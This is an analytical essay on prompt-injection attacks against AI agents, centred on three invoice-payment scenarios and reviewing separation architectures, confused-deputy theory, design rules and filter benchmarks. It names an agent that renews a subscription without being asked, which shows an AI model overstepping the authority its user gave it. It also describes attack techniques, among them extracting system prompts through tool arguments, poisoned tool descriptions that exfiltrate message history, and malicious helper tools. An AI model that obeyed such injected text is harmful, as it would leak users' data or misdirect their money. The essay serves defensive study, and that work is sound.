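Pant and colleagues make a stronger claim, that no training can guarantee perfect protection in a model that processes everything in one shared pipeline. Their proof concerns a property they call Semantic-Faithful Control (SFC). Let $s$ be the trusted text, $u$ and $u'$ two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and $Y$ the probabilities of the model's possible actions. $\Pi_{\text{ctrl}}$ keeps only the decisions that matter for security, such as whether to refuse a request, authorise a tool call or write to memory. A model has SFC if

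$$u\equiv u' \;\Longrightarrow\; \Pi_{\text{ctrl}}\,Y(s\,\|\,u)=\Pi_{\text{ctrl}}\,Y(s\,\|\,u')$$

for every choice of texts, where $\|$ means joining them together. If Acme's invoice arrives once in plain text and once in an encoding that spells out the same words, the agent should make the same decision about paying it.

The proof starts with provenance. Suppose someone sees the model's internal representation $z$ of a piece of text and has to guess whether the text was trusted. Trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and their representations follow distributions $p$ and $q$. The best strategy is to pick whichever source makes $z$ more likely, and it fails with probability

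$$P=\tfrac12\sum_z \min\{p(z),q(z)\}=\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV}).$$

TV is the total variation distance between $p$ and $q$, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The error is half of $1 - \text{TV}$, so it is 1% when TV is 0.98 and zero only when $p$ and $q$ don't overlap.

Next comes the attention calculation. At a position $c$ that influences an action, the model adds up contributions from the positions it can see, and the sum splits into a trusted part $T$ and an untrusted part $U$:

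$$\tilde h_c=\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_{cj}W_Vh_j+\sum_{j\in U}\alpha_{cj}W_Vh_j.$$

Here $h_j$ is the representation at position $j$, $\alpha_{cj}$ is the attention weight from position $c$ to position $j$, and $W_V$ is a learned matrix. If the weights on untrusted positions were all zero wherever the model chooses its actions, it couldn't use the untrusted text. So in any useful model of this type, that text enters the computation.

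People can write the same content in endlessly many ways, but training covers only a finite number of them. Nothing in the architecture carries correct behaviour over to the rest, so good behaviour in training can't guarantee SFC everywhere.

The provenance step depends on an overlap that Pant and colleagues assume for the representations that matter but can derive only for the initial embeddings, where a word gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. When text was tokenized with three models' vocabularies, 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. But attention soon mixes in the surrounding text, including the role tags, so the same word can be represented differently in a system prompt and in an email. As evidence that the overlap survives, they used maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between system prompts and user messages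 inside Llama 3.1 8B. The distance rose from 0.61 at the embeddings to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. However, two distributions can be a moderate distance apart on this measure without overlapping at all, so these figures don't show that the assumption holds.

Even if it failed, agents might be no safer. The formula gives the error of the best possible guesser, which would use even a faint trace of a tag. The role-tag experiments suggest that real models rely on style even when that trace is present.

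The proof also treats the lack of a guarantee as a failure. Training doesn't ensure the right decision on a text $u^*$ that it didn't cover, but it doesn't follow, as the proof concludes, that SFC fails on $u^*$. Practising a few hundred sums doesn't guarantee that a pupil will get every future sum right, but the pupil may still have learned to add. The argument does support the weaker claim that training alone can't certify SFC.

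SFC is also an odd proxy for security against injection. An agent could satisfy it perfectly while obeying every injected instruction, however the attacker encoded it, and could violate it without helping any attacker, for example by paying plain-text invoices but refusing encoded ones.

The theorem also rules out only perfect defence. It is compatible with attacks that succeed once in a billion attempts and with attacks that succeed nine times in ten, so it can't explain the rates that researchers measure. It also exempts some important designs, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, and typed attention, which has hard rules about which positions may draw on which. The most important exemption in practice is for external policy engines, where a separate program authorises the tool calls. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to an agent if ordinary code checks the model's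 calls to the payment tool, even if the model is easy to manipulate.

### Objections to the explanation

Even if every premise is true, models might learn provenance well enough in practice. Attack success rates on some static tests are already below 2%, and a bank can accept a very small risk without a theorem. But Ye and colleagues distinguish between perceiving that a command came from a web page, which would protect against any wording, and recognising a familiar type of attack, which protects only until someone invents a new one. A low success rate on a static benchmark could reflect either. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's fixed-target and near-target results in *On Task, Off Track* is at least partly consistent with recognising familiar attacks, because a model that tracked where its instructions came from should have resisted both kinds.

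Users may not want strict separation, either. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heads of Security* that an agent installing a software package has to follow instructions from an outside source. So does an agent asked to work through the comments on a document. In these cases the user has delegated some decisions to the text, and the agent has to work out how many, which it can't do by treating all outside text as inert data.

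People also lack a hard boundary between instructions and data. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay by the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan published on Schneier on Security, begins with a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. No sensible worker would hand over the money, even though the order and the demand arrive in the same voice through the same speaker. So a shared stream isn't enough to make a listener easy to hijack. Schneier and Raghavan attribute some of LLMs' weakness to choices that developers could change, such as training them to be overconfident and obsequious. But the Berkman Klein Center's page of the same title (2026) quotes them as saying that resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science".

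The drive-through worker has some advantages over an agent, though. The worker doesn't have to judge the words to know that the voice from the speaker isn't the manager's. A thief also can't practise on a thousand copies of the worker before driving up. When fraudsters can make many attempts on people, as with false invoices, some attempts succeed.

### Building separation into the model

If the lack of built-in separation is the cause, adding separation should help. Researchers have tried this by changing the embeddings or the attention calculation. In both cases the application marks the untrusted tokens for the model through a channel an attacker can't write to.

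ISE, a segment-embedding method proposed in 2024, adds a learned set of numbers to each token according to the token's role. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs so that each $(a,b)$ becomes $(-b,a)$. Every word therefore has two versions, one for instructions and one for data. The team fine-tuned six base models with this rotation on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks, and compared them with models that used delimiters and a prompt to mark the data.

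ASIDE raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points. On one standard set of injections, the average attack success rate dropped from 14.7% to 4.9%. On StruQ's out-of-distribution attacks, it fell only from 45% to 36%, and nearly all of that drop came from two models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. On the other four, attacks still succeeded about half the time. Segment embeddings barely improved on the delimiters in any of these tests. The rotation does have an effect, since the ASIDE model obeyed injected text almost twice as often when the researchers gave that text the embeddings meant for instructions.

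Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as the kind of separation their theorem calls for. That seems too generous. The rotation guarantees that a model can tell data from instructions at the first layer, but the model still has to learn how to use that distinction. ASIDE's designers also tested it only on single exchanges, without tools. When Shilov and colleagues adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the model largely lost the ability to call tools, completing 10% of AgentDojo's tasks and almost none on three other agent benchmarks. Shilov and colleagues were promoting a rival method, although they tried several adaptations of ASIDE and kept the best. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025), another change to the architecture, reports a drop of only 1.27 points in following ordinary instructions, but on a benchmark that involves no tools.

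The rival method, Heads of Security, works on attention. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which do the attention calculation in parallel with different learned weights. Shilov and colleagues give each head a set of gates, one for each combination of trust levels. The weight that position $c$ gives to position $j$ becomes

$$\alpha_{cj}\;\propto\;\sigma(g)\,e^{\,q_c\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}},$$

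where the exponential is the usual attention score and $\sigma(g)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. In the split sum above, this lets a head shrink the untrusted part. Heads that deal with instructions can mostly ignore an email while others go on reading it. Training changes only the gates, which come to 46,080 numbers in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

This held up much better against adaptive attacks. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train attacking models against several targets and recorded the highest success rate on each. These rates were 97% against undefended GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against the same model with SecAlign, a fine-tuning defence, and 10% against the model with the gates. On the Llama model they were 99%, 82% and 1%. The 10% may be too low, because the strongest attacker against the gates had trained against SecAlign. The attacker that trained on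 the gated model succeeded so rarely that it probably had little to learn from. An attacker with full access to the model's internals still succeeded 50% of the time, using roughly three times as much compute, which is consistent with a gate that never closes completely.

The gates had side effects. The Llama model's score on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks rose from 53.7% to 58.5%, but its score on another agent benchmark, AgentDyn, fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. GPT-OSS-20B also became less likely to warn the user. When asked to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, it flagged 11% of the injected instructions without the gates and 3% with them.

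Zhang and colleagues suppress untrusted text more forcefully. They sort tokens into four "rings" (the developer, the model itself, the user and other trusted sources, and untrusted sources) and add a large penalty to the attention score whenever the model's or the user's tokens attend to the untrusted ring. On Llama 3 8B, attacks optimised with full access to the model succeeded 1.44% of the time, compared with 50.71% on the original model. Fine-tuning on the same data without the new architecture reduced the rate to 3.19%, so most of the gain came from training. The architecture mattered more against a second optimised attack, which succeeded 19.69% of the time after fine-tuning alone and less than 2% with the rings.

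These results depend on convenient labels. In the training data and the matching test set, the surrounding document counts as trusted and only the injected sentence is labelled untrusted, so the model learns to ignore a passage that someone has already identified as the attack. A real mail program can establish only that the whole email came from outside. If it puts the whole email in the untrusted ring, the model will suppress the invoice along with the injection, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest finer labels, or a detector to pick out the suspicious parts, but a detector would bring back the guesswork that the labels were supposed to replace.

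The theorem's exemption for typed attention has the same drawback. A mask that keeps untrusted text out of every decision would also stop the agent from reading the account number. If the mask lets the account number through, it also lets in other text, and the model again has to judge what to do with that text.

### The three invoice cases

The explanation best describes Case A, in which an email contains a planted request to forward the user's mail. The request appears a few lines from the user's own words, in the same language and the same sequence, and the agent acts on it as if the user had written it. The application identifies the whole email as untrusted, and the agent needs only facts from it. Attention gates suit this situation well, although they would make the attack harder rather than impossible.

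The poisoned tool description in case C also shares the stream, but a source label could make the problem worse. Heads of Security normally treats the system prompt as trusted, and OpenAI's interface puts tool definitions there, so the poisoned description would be trusted as much as the developer's own instructions. Shilov and colleagues say that their method enforces a trust boundary but doesn't decide where it should go. Marking all descriptions as untrusted isn't obviously better, because they are meant to tell the model how to use the tools.

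The explanation doesn't fit case B, which has no planted instruction. The agent correctly treats the false account number as data, and a model with a perfect separation score would still send the money to the thief. The argument's conclusion is true of this case in the broad sense that untrusted text affected the agent's action, but a genuine invoice would affect it too. Parameterised queries have the same limit. They stop a visitor's input from running as a command, but they don't stop the database from storing a false account number.

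## The second explanation: borrowed authority

A second explanation concerns permissions instead of text, and it covers the false account number in case B as well as planted instructions. An agent acts with its user's authority no matter who wrote the text that led to the action, and its tools usually can't check whether that person had any right to request it.

### Hardy's compiler

Security engineers met this problem long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved usage statistics, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to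 the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write there, so the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. Preventing the compiler from writing to other directories would break a feature that customers used. Blocking writes to its own directory wouldn't work either, because some people might have legitimate access to files there. Protecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, but became unsafe when the engineers gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Similarly, adding a payment tool to an agent can make a harmless email reader dangerous without any change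 to the model.

The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and its own special permission. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Authority that applies automatically like this, whatever the request, is called ambient authority.

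Tymshare first added a command that let a program "switch hats" and state whose authority it was using. That would have stopped the customer, but the engineers soon had programs that needed more than two authorities, and permissions that had nothing to do with files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which identify a resource and grant permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without a capability for the billing file couldn't ask the compiler to overwrite it.

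An ordinary agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its credentials let it read all the user's mail, write to anyone and spend money. Other people's text influences how it uses those credentials, and the tools check the credentials but not where the request came from. An outsider can therefore direct authority that only the user has. Case B is closest to Hardy's accident, since neither contains a planted instruction. In both, someone supplies a name or number, and a program with more authority than that person enters it where a name or number is expected. In case A, the attacker also chooses the action.

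Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave the first formal definition of a program's freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which means that untrusted inputs can't influence trusted results. An agent can't pay an invoice without violating strict integrity, because the amount and the account number come from outside. A usable rule for agents therefore has to permit some influence from untrusted text and forbid the rest.

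### Whether the old remedy still works

David C calls an LLM "inherently confusable", in contrast to deputies like Hardy's compiler, which developers can fix. Developers who design a system around an LLM should assume that a successful injection does as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong technology for it.

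Capabilities worked for the compiler because a programmer decided in advance which authority went with which operation. The line of code that saves the statistics uses one capability, the line that writes the debugging output uses another, and nothing a customer types can swap them. In an agent, the model makes that choice at run time, after reading the attacker's text. If the agent holds one capability for sending mail and another for paying Acme, the planted paragraph in case A can still cause it to use the mail capability. Switching hats fails for the same reason. An agent that has mistaken the attacker's request for the user's will state that it is acting for the user.

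This defeats the remedy only if the model holds the capabilities. Ordinary code could grant them instead, before the agent opens the email. Given the request "pay the invoice Acme emailed me", it could grant permission to read one message and make one payment to the account listed for Acme in the user's contacts. The model would be as easy to confuse as before, but the attacker in case A would gain nothing by confusing it. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post from the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for managing confusable agents. So David C's phrase describes the model accurately, but a system containing the model isn't necessarily as confusable. David C also advises constraining the system's actions with safeguards that don't use an LLM, which would be pointless if every such system were as confusable as the model.

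The harder problem is working out what the user has authorised. Tymshare's customer named one file, but a user who says "deal with my inbox" hasn't named anything. Even the invoice request identifies the payee through an email that a stranger may have written. If Acme is missing from the contacts, the only account number available is the one in that email.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example with no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The company may well permit payments of that size to that vendor, but it never asked the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI writes that "a runtime credential is not task authority," and recommends limiting permissions to the task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

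Someone or something has to turn a vague request into exact permissions. If the user does it every time, the agent saves them less work. An LLM could do it before the agent reads any mail, which would prevent the attackers in cases A and B from influencing the decision, but the LLM might grant permissions that are too broad or too narrow.

### Three rules of thumb

Some simpler rules avoid interpreting the user's request. They restrict which powers an agent may have at the same time.

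*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending the data out. Willison listed more than a dozen products where researchers had found this weakness, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data left by. These repairs are good evidence for the authority explanation because they worked by removing one of the agent's powers, without requiring the model to get better at recognising injections.

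People who assemble their own agents have no vendor to do this for them, and Willison thinks MCP makes matters worse by encouraging users to mix tools from different sources. GitHub's MCP server alone could read both private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and then publish what it found. External communication is also hard to remove completely, because any tool that requests a web page or loads an image can send data out in the request.

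The invoice agent has all three parts of the trifecta. If its developer removes the email-sending tool, the attack in case A fails and the agent can still pay Acme. The attack in case B still works. The trifecta concerns data theft, and an agent with no private data could still pay the wrong account.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. The limit applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections. If a task needs all three properties, a human or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

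Meta applies this to an email assistant, which could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, by running in a test environment with no real data, or by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent's powers can also change partway through a session. For example, the agent might browse the web first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

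Paying an emailed invoice needs all three properties, so under this rule the user would have to approve the payment. Requiring approval for outgoing mail would probably stop case A, because a request to forward private messages to an unknown address looks odd. Requiring approval for the payment gives the user only a chance of stopping case B, because the confirmation box would show an account number that matches the invoice and that most people couldn't recognise as wrong. Meta says a compliant design can still fail if users confirm warnings blindly. It also concedes that the rule doesn't suit some of the agents people most want, such as those that run in the background with nobody there to ask.

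The strictest of the three rules comes from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C quotes. A model that reads someone's text should keep no more privileges than that person has. The rule as they worded it doesn't cover text from several parties at once, but the natural extension is that the agent keeps only the permissions they all share:

$$P_{\text{agent}}=P_{\text{user}}\cap P_1\cap P_2\cap\dots\cap P_n,$$

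where $P_i$ is the set of things that party $i$ may do. A stranger who sends the user an email may not read the user's other mail or spend the user's money. Once the agent has opened the invoice, it may not do so either, and cases A and B both fail. So does the legitimate payment, since Acme has no right to withdraw money from the user's account. The agent could still summarise the invoice for the user, who would then have to pay it.

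A developer could make the payment possible again by splitting the agent in two. One part, with no access to tools, would read the email and pass on only an amount and an account number. The other part would make the payment. This blocks the planted paragraph in case A but not the false account number in case B, because the first part is supposed to pass on an account number.

None of these rules relies on the model's judgement, which is an advantage over asking it to be careful. But the invoice task requires the agent to spend the user's money on the basis of a stranger's text. A rule that forbids this also forbids the task, so a rule that permits the task needs some other way to tell Acme from a thief.

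### Tool descriptions

In case C, an installed tool's description includes an instruction for the agent to do something extra before any payment. Separating instructions from data doesn't help here, because the model is supposed to follow the description as an instruction.

The rules of thumb don't settle the matter either, because how they apply depends on whether the developer counts tool descriptions as untrusted. If the developer trusts them, an agent that handles only the company's own files seems to comply with the Rule of Two even when a stranger wrote one of its tools. Otherwise, every agent with a third-party tool has already used one of its two permitted properties. Under the privilege-drop rule, it would also start each task with no more authority than the least trusted author of its tools.

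Microsoft (2026) describes an attack pattern very close to case C. A finance team builds an agent with three tools: a list of approved vendors, an Outlook connector and a third-party server that checks bank details. The team approves the server without a separate security review. Later, a developer updates the server and adds an instruction to the tool's description, leaving the tool's name and visible summary unchanged. The instruction is to summarise the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach the summary to the agent's next request. An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier and gets a normal answer, while the server keeps the invoices.

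Microsoft bases the pattern on techniques seen in 2026 and doesn't identify a victim. The agent has permission for every action in it. The team approved the server, the analyst is allowed to see the invoices, and the request goes to an address on the approved list. Microsoft therefore advises companies to review changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to the system prompt.

A poisoned tool can work without being run. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server that the researchers controlled. The user approved a trivial tool from the second server, based on a harmless description. The next time that server launched, it supplied a different description that changed how the agent used WhatsApp's own message-sending tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to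 the attacker's number through WhatsApp, without calling the malicious tool. Running the second server in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the system, would not have stopped this, because the server only had to supply text. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) reported that phrases placed in a tool description could make an agent leak the whole conversation.

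The WhatsApp demonstration also shows that a confirmation box may offer little protection. The agent's program asked the user to approve the message, but the box showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the stolen text was far to the right of a short greeting, out of view unless the user scrolled across.

In a second experiment, the researchers used no malicious server and only sent the user a WhatsApp message. This also worked, but it leaked only the contacts and took more effort. They suggested that models might give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions. Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models and found some more vulnerable to attacks through results and others to attacks through descriptions, which suggests that this weighting varies a great deal between models. Invariant Labs sells security products for agents and gave no success rates, so its post shows that these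 attacks are possible but provides little evidence of how often they work.

*Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, examined malicious tools that the agent does call. The attacker presents such a tool as a helper for a popular one, for instance by claiming that it puts the popular tool's input in the right format. The agent reads the claim and runs the helper just before or just after the popular tool. The helper can then copy the data passing through it, which the researchers call harvesting, or alter it, which they call polluting. In one demonstration, a helper for a video search tool worked as advertised on most topics but replaced searches about a particular political candidate.

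The team built a scanner that writes a malicious helper for a given tool, sets up a test agent and checks whether the attack works end to end. They ran it on 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents. In at least 75% of cases, the helper entered the agent's sequence of actions. Harvesting then worked on 72% of those tools and polluting on 68%, or roughly half of all 66 in each case. These figures are the shares of tools for which the scanner found a working attack with the helper already installed, so they don't estimate how likely an ordinary user is to encounter a malicious helper. A user could plausibly install one by accident, though, because LangChain's documentation recommends importing tools in sets, and some public collections accept new tools without review.

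#### Isolated planning

In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured attacks in which the poisoned tool needn't run. They altered the descriptions of about 40% of the tools in AgentDojo, choosing ones that agents seldom use. Each altered description contained an instruction to call a sensitive tool first, such as the one for sending money. They then tested five existing defences with GPT-4o. The defences stopped some attacks, but attack success rates stayed fairly high. Agents under attack still completed most of the users' tasks, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

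Two of the five defences, DRIFT and Progent, generate a security policy that limits which tools the agent may use. The researchers added text to the poisoned descriptions to mislead these policy generators. Drafting permissions before the agent reads its mail therefore has a weakness, because the policy generator may still need to read the tool descriptions, and in case C the attacker has written one of them.

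Shi and colleagues propose a defence called Tool-Guard. Before each tool call runs, an LLM checks whether the call fits the user's request and whether its arguments come from that request or an earlier tool result. This LLM doesn't receive the tool descriptions. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves the tool to a separate list. The agent then plans its next step twice, once with each list, so a poisoned description on one list can't affect how the agent uses the tools on the other.

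| Attack on GPT-4o-mini | No defence | Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original poisoned descriptions | 10.31% | 0% |
| Descriptions with excuses written for both checks | 6.19% | 0% |
| Descriptions optimised with PAIR | 15.45% | 2.06% |
| Descriptions optimised with TAP | 13.40% | 0% |

PAIR and TAP are automated methods, originally for jailbreaking, that keep rewriting an attack until it works. The percentages match whole numbers of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, so 2.06% is two tasks. A score of zero out of 97 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The models in the study are also old now.

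The researchers then removed the separate lists and kept only the checks. On GPT-4o, attacks succeeded no more often than before, but the agent completed 27% of the users' tasks under attack instead of 59%. So the checks do most of the blocking, and the separate lists mainly help the agent finish the user's task after an attack is blocked. The complete system uses about 45% more tokens than an undefended agent and takes about 3.7 times as long.

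Tool-Guard is a defence for case C and probably wouldn't help in case B. It checks, as its second test, that an argument comes from either the request or an earlier tool result, so the false account number would probably pass because it comes from an earlier tool result.

The authority explanation suggests a sensible rule that each description should govern only its own tool. A weather tool's maker may explain how to request a forecast but not how to send mail. But Shi and colleagues point out that many harmless descriptions refer to other tools, for example by telling the agent to confirm the user's identity before any transfer. A ban on such references would break those tools. It could also miss the helpers that Li and colleagues built, which may only have to describe a service they actually provide.

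### The same design in six coding agents

If the trouble comes from the design, an attack on one agent should work on others built in the same way. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, tested this on six products that write and run code for developers: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. The attacker in the study controls one external tool that the victim has connected, but can't change the model or its prompt, or call the agent's built-in tools.

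The team first extracted each agent's system prompt. Models often refuse to reveal it when asked directly, but when a tool listed the same information as one of its arguments, they tended to fill it in like any other field. This method recovered more information than the alternatives in 18 of 25 pairings of agent and model. It shows that tool arguments can carry information out of an agent as well as into it.

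With that knowledge, the researchers tailored an attack to each agent. Their tool's description led the agent to call the tool, which then returned a request to run a command on the user's computer. The command ran in every pairing of agent and model they tested.

The six products have different makers and prompts and can run on models from several companies, but they share an agent loop. Each puts the descriptions, arguments and results of outside tools into the same context that the model uses to control the built-in tools, one of which can run commands with the user's permissions. The attacker has no access to that tool but can influence the model, which does, just as Tymshare's customer influenced a program with access the customer lacked. LangChain and LlamaIndex agents also choose tools by reading descriptions written by the tools' suppliers, which may be why Li and colleagues could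 attack both.

These results make it hard to blame a single careless vendor, but they are weaker evidence about the cause, because the study had no agent with a different design for comparison. The agents' models may also share weaknesses from their training. Better evidence would come from keeping the model fixed and changing only what the agent is allowed to do.

### Bugs that a patch can fix

Some failures of agent software are ordinary programming errors and are little evidence of whether agents can be secured. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (4 August 2026) describes such an error in the company's service for running agents. A logged-in caller could send a message containing what looked like the model's own tool call, and the agent's program would run the tool without consulting the model. AWS changed the service to reject such messages, and customers didn't have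 to do anything. The failure didn't involve a language model, so it isn't evidence that language models confuse instructions with data.

A bug in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, could be mistaken for an architectural problem. According to The Hacker News (2026), the extension starts one of nine fixed tasks when the user clicks a specific button on Anthropic's website. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The extension didn't check whether a person had clicked, so another extension that could run code on the site could forge the click. By default the user still had to approve the task, but in the hands-off mode the task ran without approval. The attack worked whichever Claude model the user had selected.

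This is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because another extension borrows Claude's access to the user's mail. The security company LayerX used that term for an earlier flaw in the same product. But the attacker never writes anything the model reads, since the nine prompts are Anthropic's own. Browsers already mark whether a click came from a person or a script, and the researchers who found the bug say one line of code would make the extension reject forged clicks. They reported the bug in May, and Anthropic still hadn't released that fix by 14 July, but the delay doesn't make an easily fixed flaw architectural.

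Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped the forged click with three other attacks published in July and attributed all four to the same flaw. They share a flaw only in the loose sense that agents with access to private accounts are worth attacking. The extension could have rejected every forged click and still accepted every real one, because the browser provides a reliable way to tell them apart. AWS could likewise reject tool calls written by callers, who had no legitimate reason to write them for the model. A planted instruction is harder to block. In case A, the call that forwards the user's mail may be identical whether the instruction came from the user or the invoice, and an ordinary agent keeps no record of which text led to the call. A developer could build an agent that keeps this record, but only by redesigning it.

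Case C involves both kinds of fault. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user approved one description and the server later substituted another. An agent's program could catch this with a simple comparison and ask for approval again whenever a description changes. That would be a worthwhile, ordinary patch, but it wouldn't protect a user who approves a description that was malicious from the start.

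## Filtering: detectors and checks on tool calls

Developers who can't redesign an agent can add a filter, a check that tries to tell attacks from ordinary work and leaves the model and the agent loop unchanged. A filter can fail by letting an attack through or by blocking something the user wanted. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a filter's attack success rate means little without its false-positive rate, the share of ordinary tasks in which it intervenes.

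### Where a filter can act

A filter can act on a tool result before the model reads it, on the prompt as the program assembles it, or on a tool call before the program runs it.

The simplest filter on incoming text is a classifier that scores each tool result for signs of injection and rejects anything above a threshold. A common example is Protect AI's detector, which uses the small language model DeBERTa. It measures how closely a passage resembles an injection, not whether the passage would divert a particular agent from its task.

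Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, take the opposite approach and keep only what the agent needs. When the agent decides to call a tool, an LLM specifies what data should come back, in what format, and within what limits. The LLM then extracts only that data from the result. From the invoice email, the agent would receive the amount, account number and due date, but not the request to forward mail.

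This doesn't work if the agent needs a long passage of free text, such as an email to summarise. For such tasks, Yu and colleagues show the text to an LLM and check whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, the filter rejects the text or has the LLM delete the part that triggered the call. Combining this check with the parser brought the average attack success rate below 1% on AgentDojo with three open models. For every 100 tasks the agents completed, at most one attack succeeded, compared with three to six for the best of the other defences tested.

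All the attacks were standard ones from AgentDojo, so none targeted the parser, which is itself an LLM reading the attacker's text. For the invoice agent, the check for triggered tool calls could also treat a genuine invoice as an attack, because an LLM with a payment tool might reasonably respond to the invoice by paying it.

Filters on the prompt, such as delimiters around untrusted text or a repeat of the user's request, leave all the text in place. They need few resources, but the model under attack still decides what to do.

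A filter on actions can check what the agent is about to do, regardless of how the text is worded. Before the task begins, AgentDojo's Tool Filter has an LLM choose the tools that the request seems to need and withholds the others. Task Shield instead checks each step against the user's goal and blocks any that don't serve it. Such checks often use a second model as the judge, and the attacker's text may mislead that model too if it reads the whole conversation. Showing it only the request and the proposed call reduces this risk, but also gives it less information about why the agent proposed the call.

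The table shows how each type of filter would probably handle the three invoice attacks.

| Filter | Case A: planted request to forward mail | Case B: false account number | Case C: poisoned tool description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on tool results | Can flag the paragraph, but may reject the invoice with it | Finds no instruction | Doesn't read descriptions |
| Parsing to the needed fields | Drops the paragraph | Passes on the number, which has the right format | Doesn't read descriptions |
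| Delimiters or a repeated request | Makes the model less likely to obey | No effect | Little effect, since the description isn't in a tool result |
| Choosing tools in advance | Withholds the email-sending tool | Keeps the payment tool | Works only if the extra step needs a withheld tool |
| Judging each tool call | Can block the forwarding | Allows the payment, which the user asked for | Can block the extra call, unless it looks like part of paying |

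No filter in the table stops case B. Checking the account number against the user's contacts might stop it, but that check wouldn't need a language model.

In case C, the LLM presumably has to read the poisoned description to choose tools in advance, so this approach has the same weakness as the policy generators that Shi and colleagues misled.

### Attacks stopped and work blocked

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error for several defences, including its own. The tests used an enlarged version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases and 97 ordinary tasks, on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. The injected text took one of three forms: an urgent order, a passage imitating a tool's documentation, or a terse command in a data field. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-Max, with the attack figures averaged over the three forms.

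| Defence | Attack success rate | False-positive rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.22% | 0% | 85.57% | 57.73% |
| Delimiters | 28.14% | 0% | 85.57% | 60.28% |
| Repeated request | 29.81% | 0% | 87.63% | 60.59% |
| DeBERTa detector | 17.88% | 63.92% | 54.64% | 30.20% |
| Tool Filter | 0% | 95.88% | 6.19% | 9.44% |
| Task Shield | 5.66% | 12.37% | 76.29% | 50.31% |
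| MELON | 1.67% | 14.43% | 74.23% | 41.10% |
| AttriGuard | 7.26% | 23.71% | 76.29% | 74.89% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 4.12% | 80.41% | 82.49% |

Tool Filter let no attack through, but it intervened in 93 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The agent completed six of them, compared with 83 when it had no defence. Blocking every attack this way isn't much of an achievement, because an agent without the tools to do its job is also hard to hijack. The result seems peculiar to this model. On GPT-4o the same filter had a false-positive rate of 17.53%, and attacks succeeded 5.58% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think the fixed list of tools cut off legitimate tasks partway through. A fixed list carries this risk because an agent may only discover which tools it needs as it works.

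The DeBERTa detector intervened in 61% to 65% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, yet attacks still succeeded 10% to 18% of the time. On Qwen3-Max, it was weakest against attack text that imitated documentation, which succeeded in 41% of cases. Nasr and colleagues exploited the same weakness with texts that resembled office procedures.

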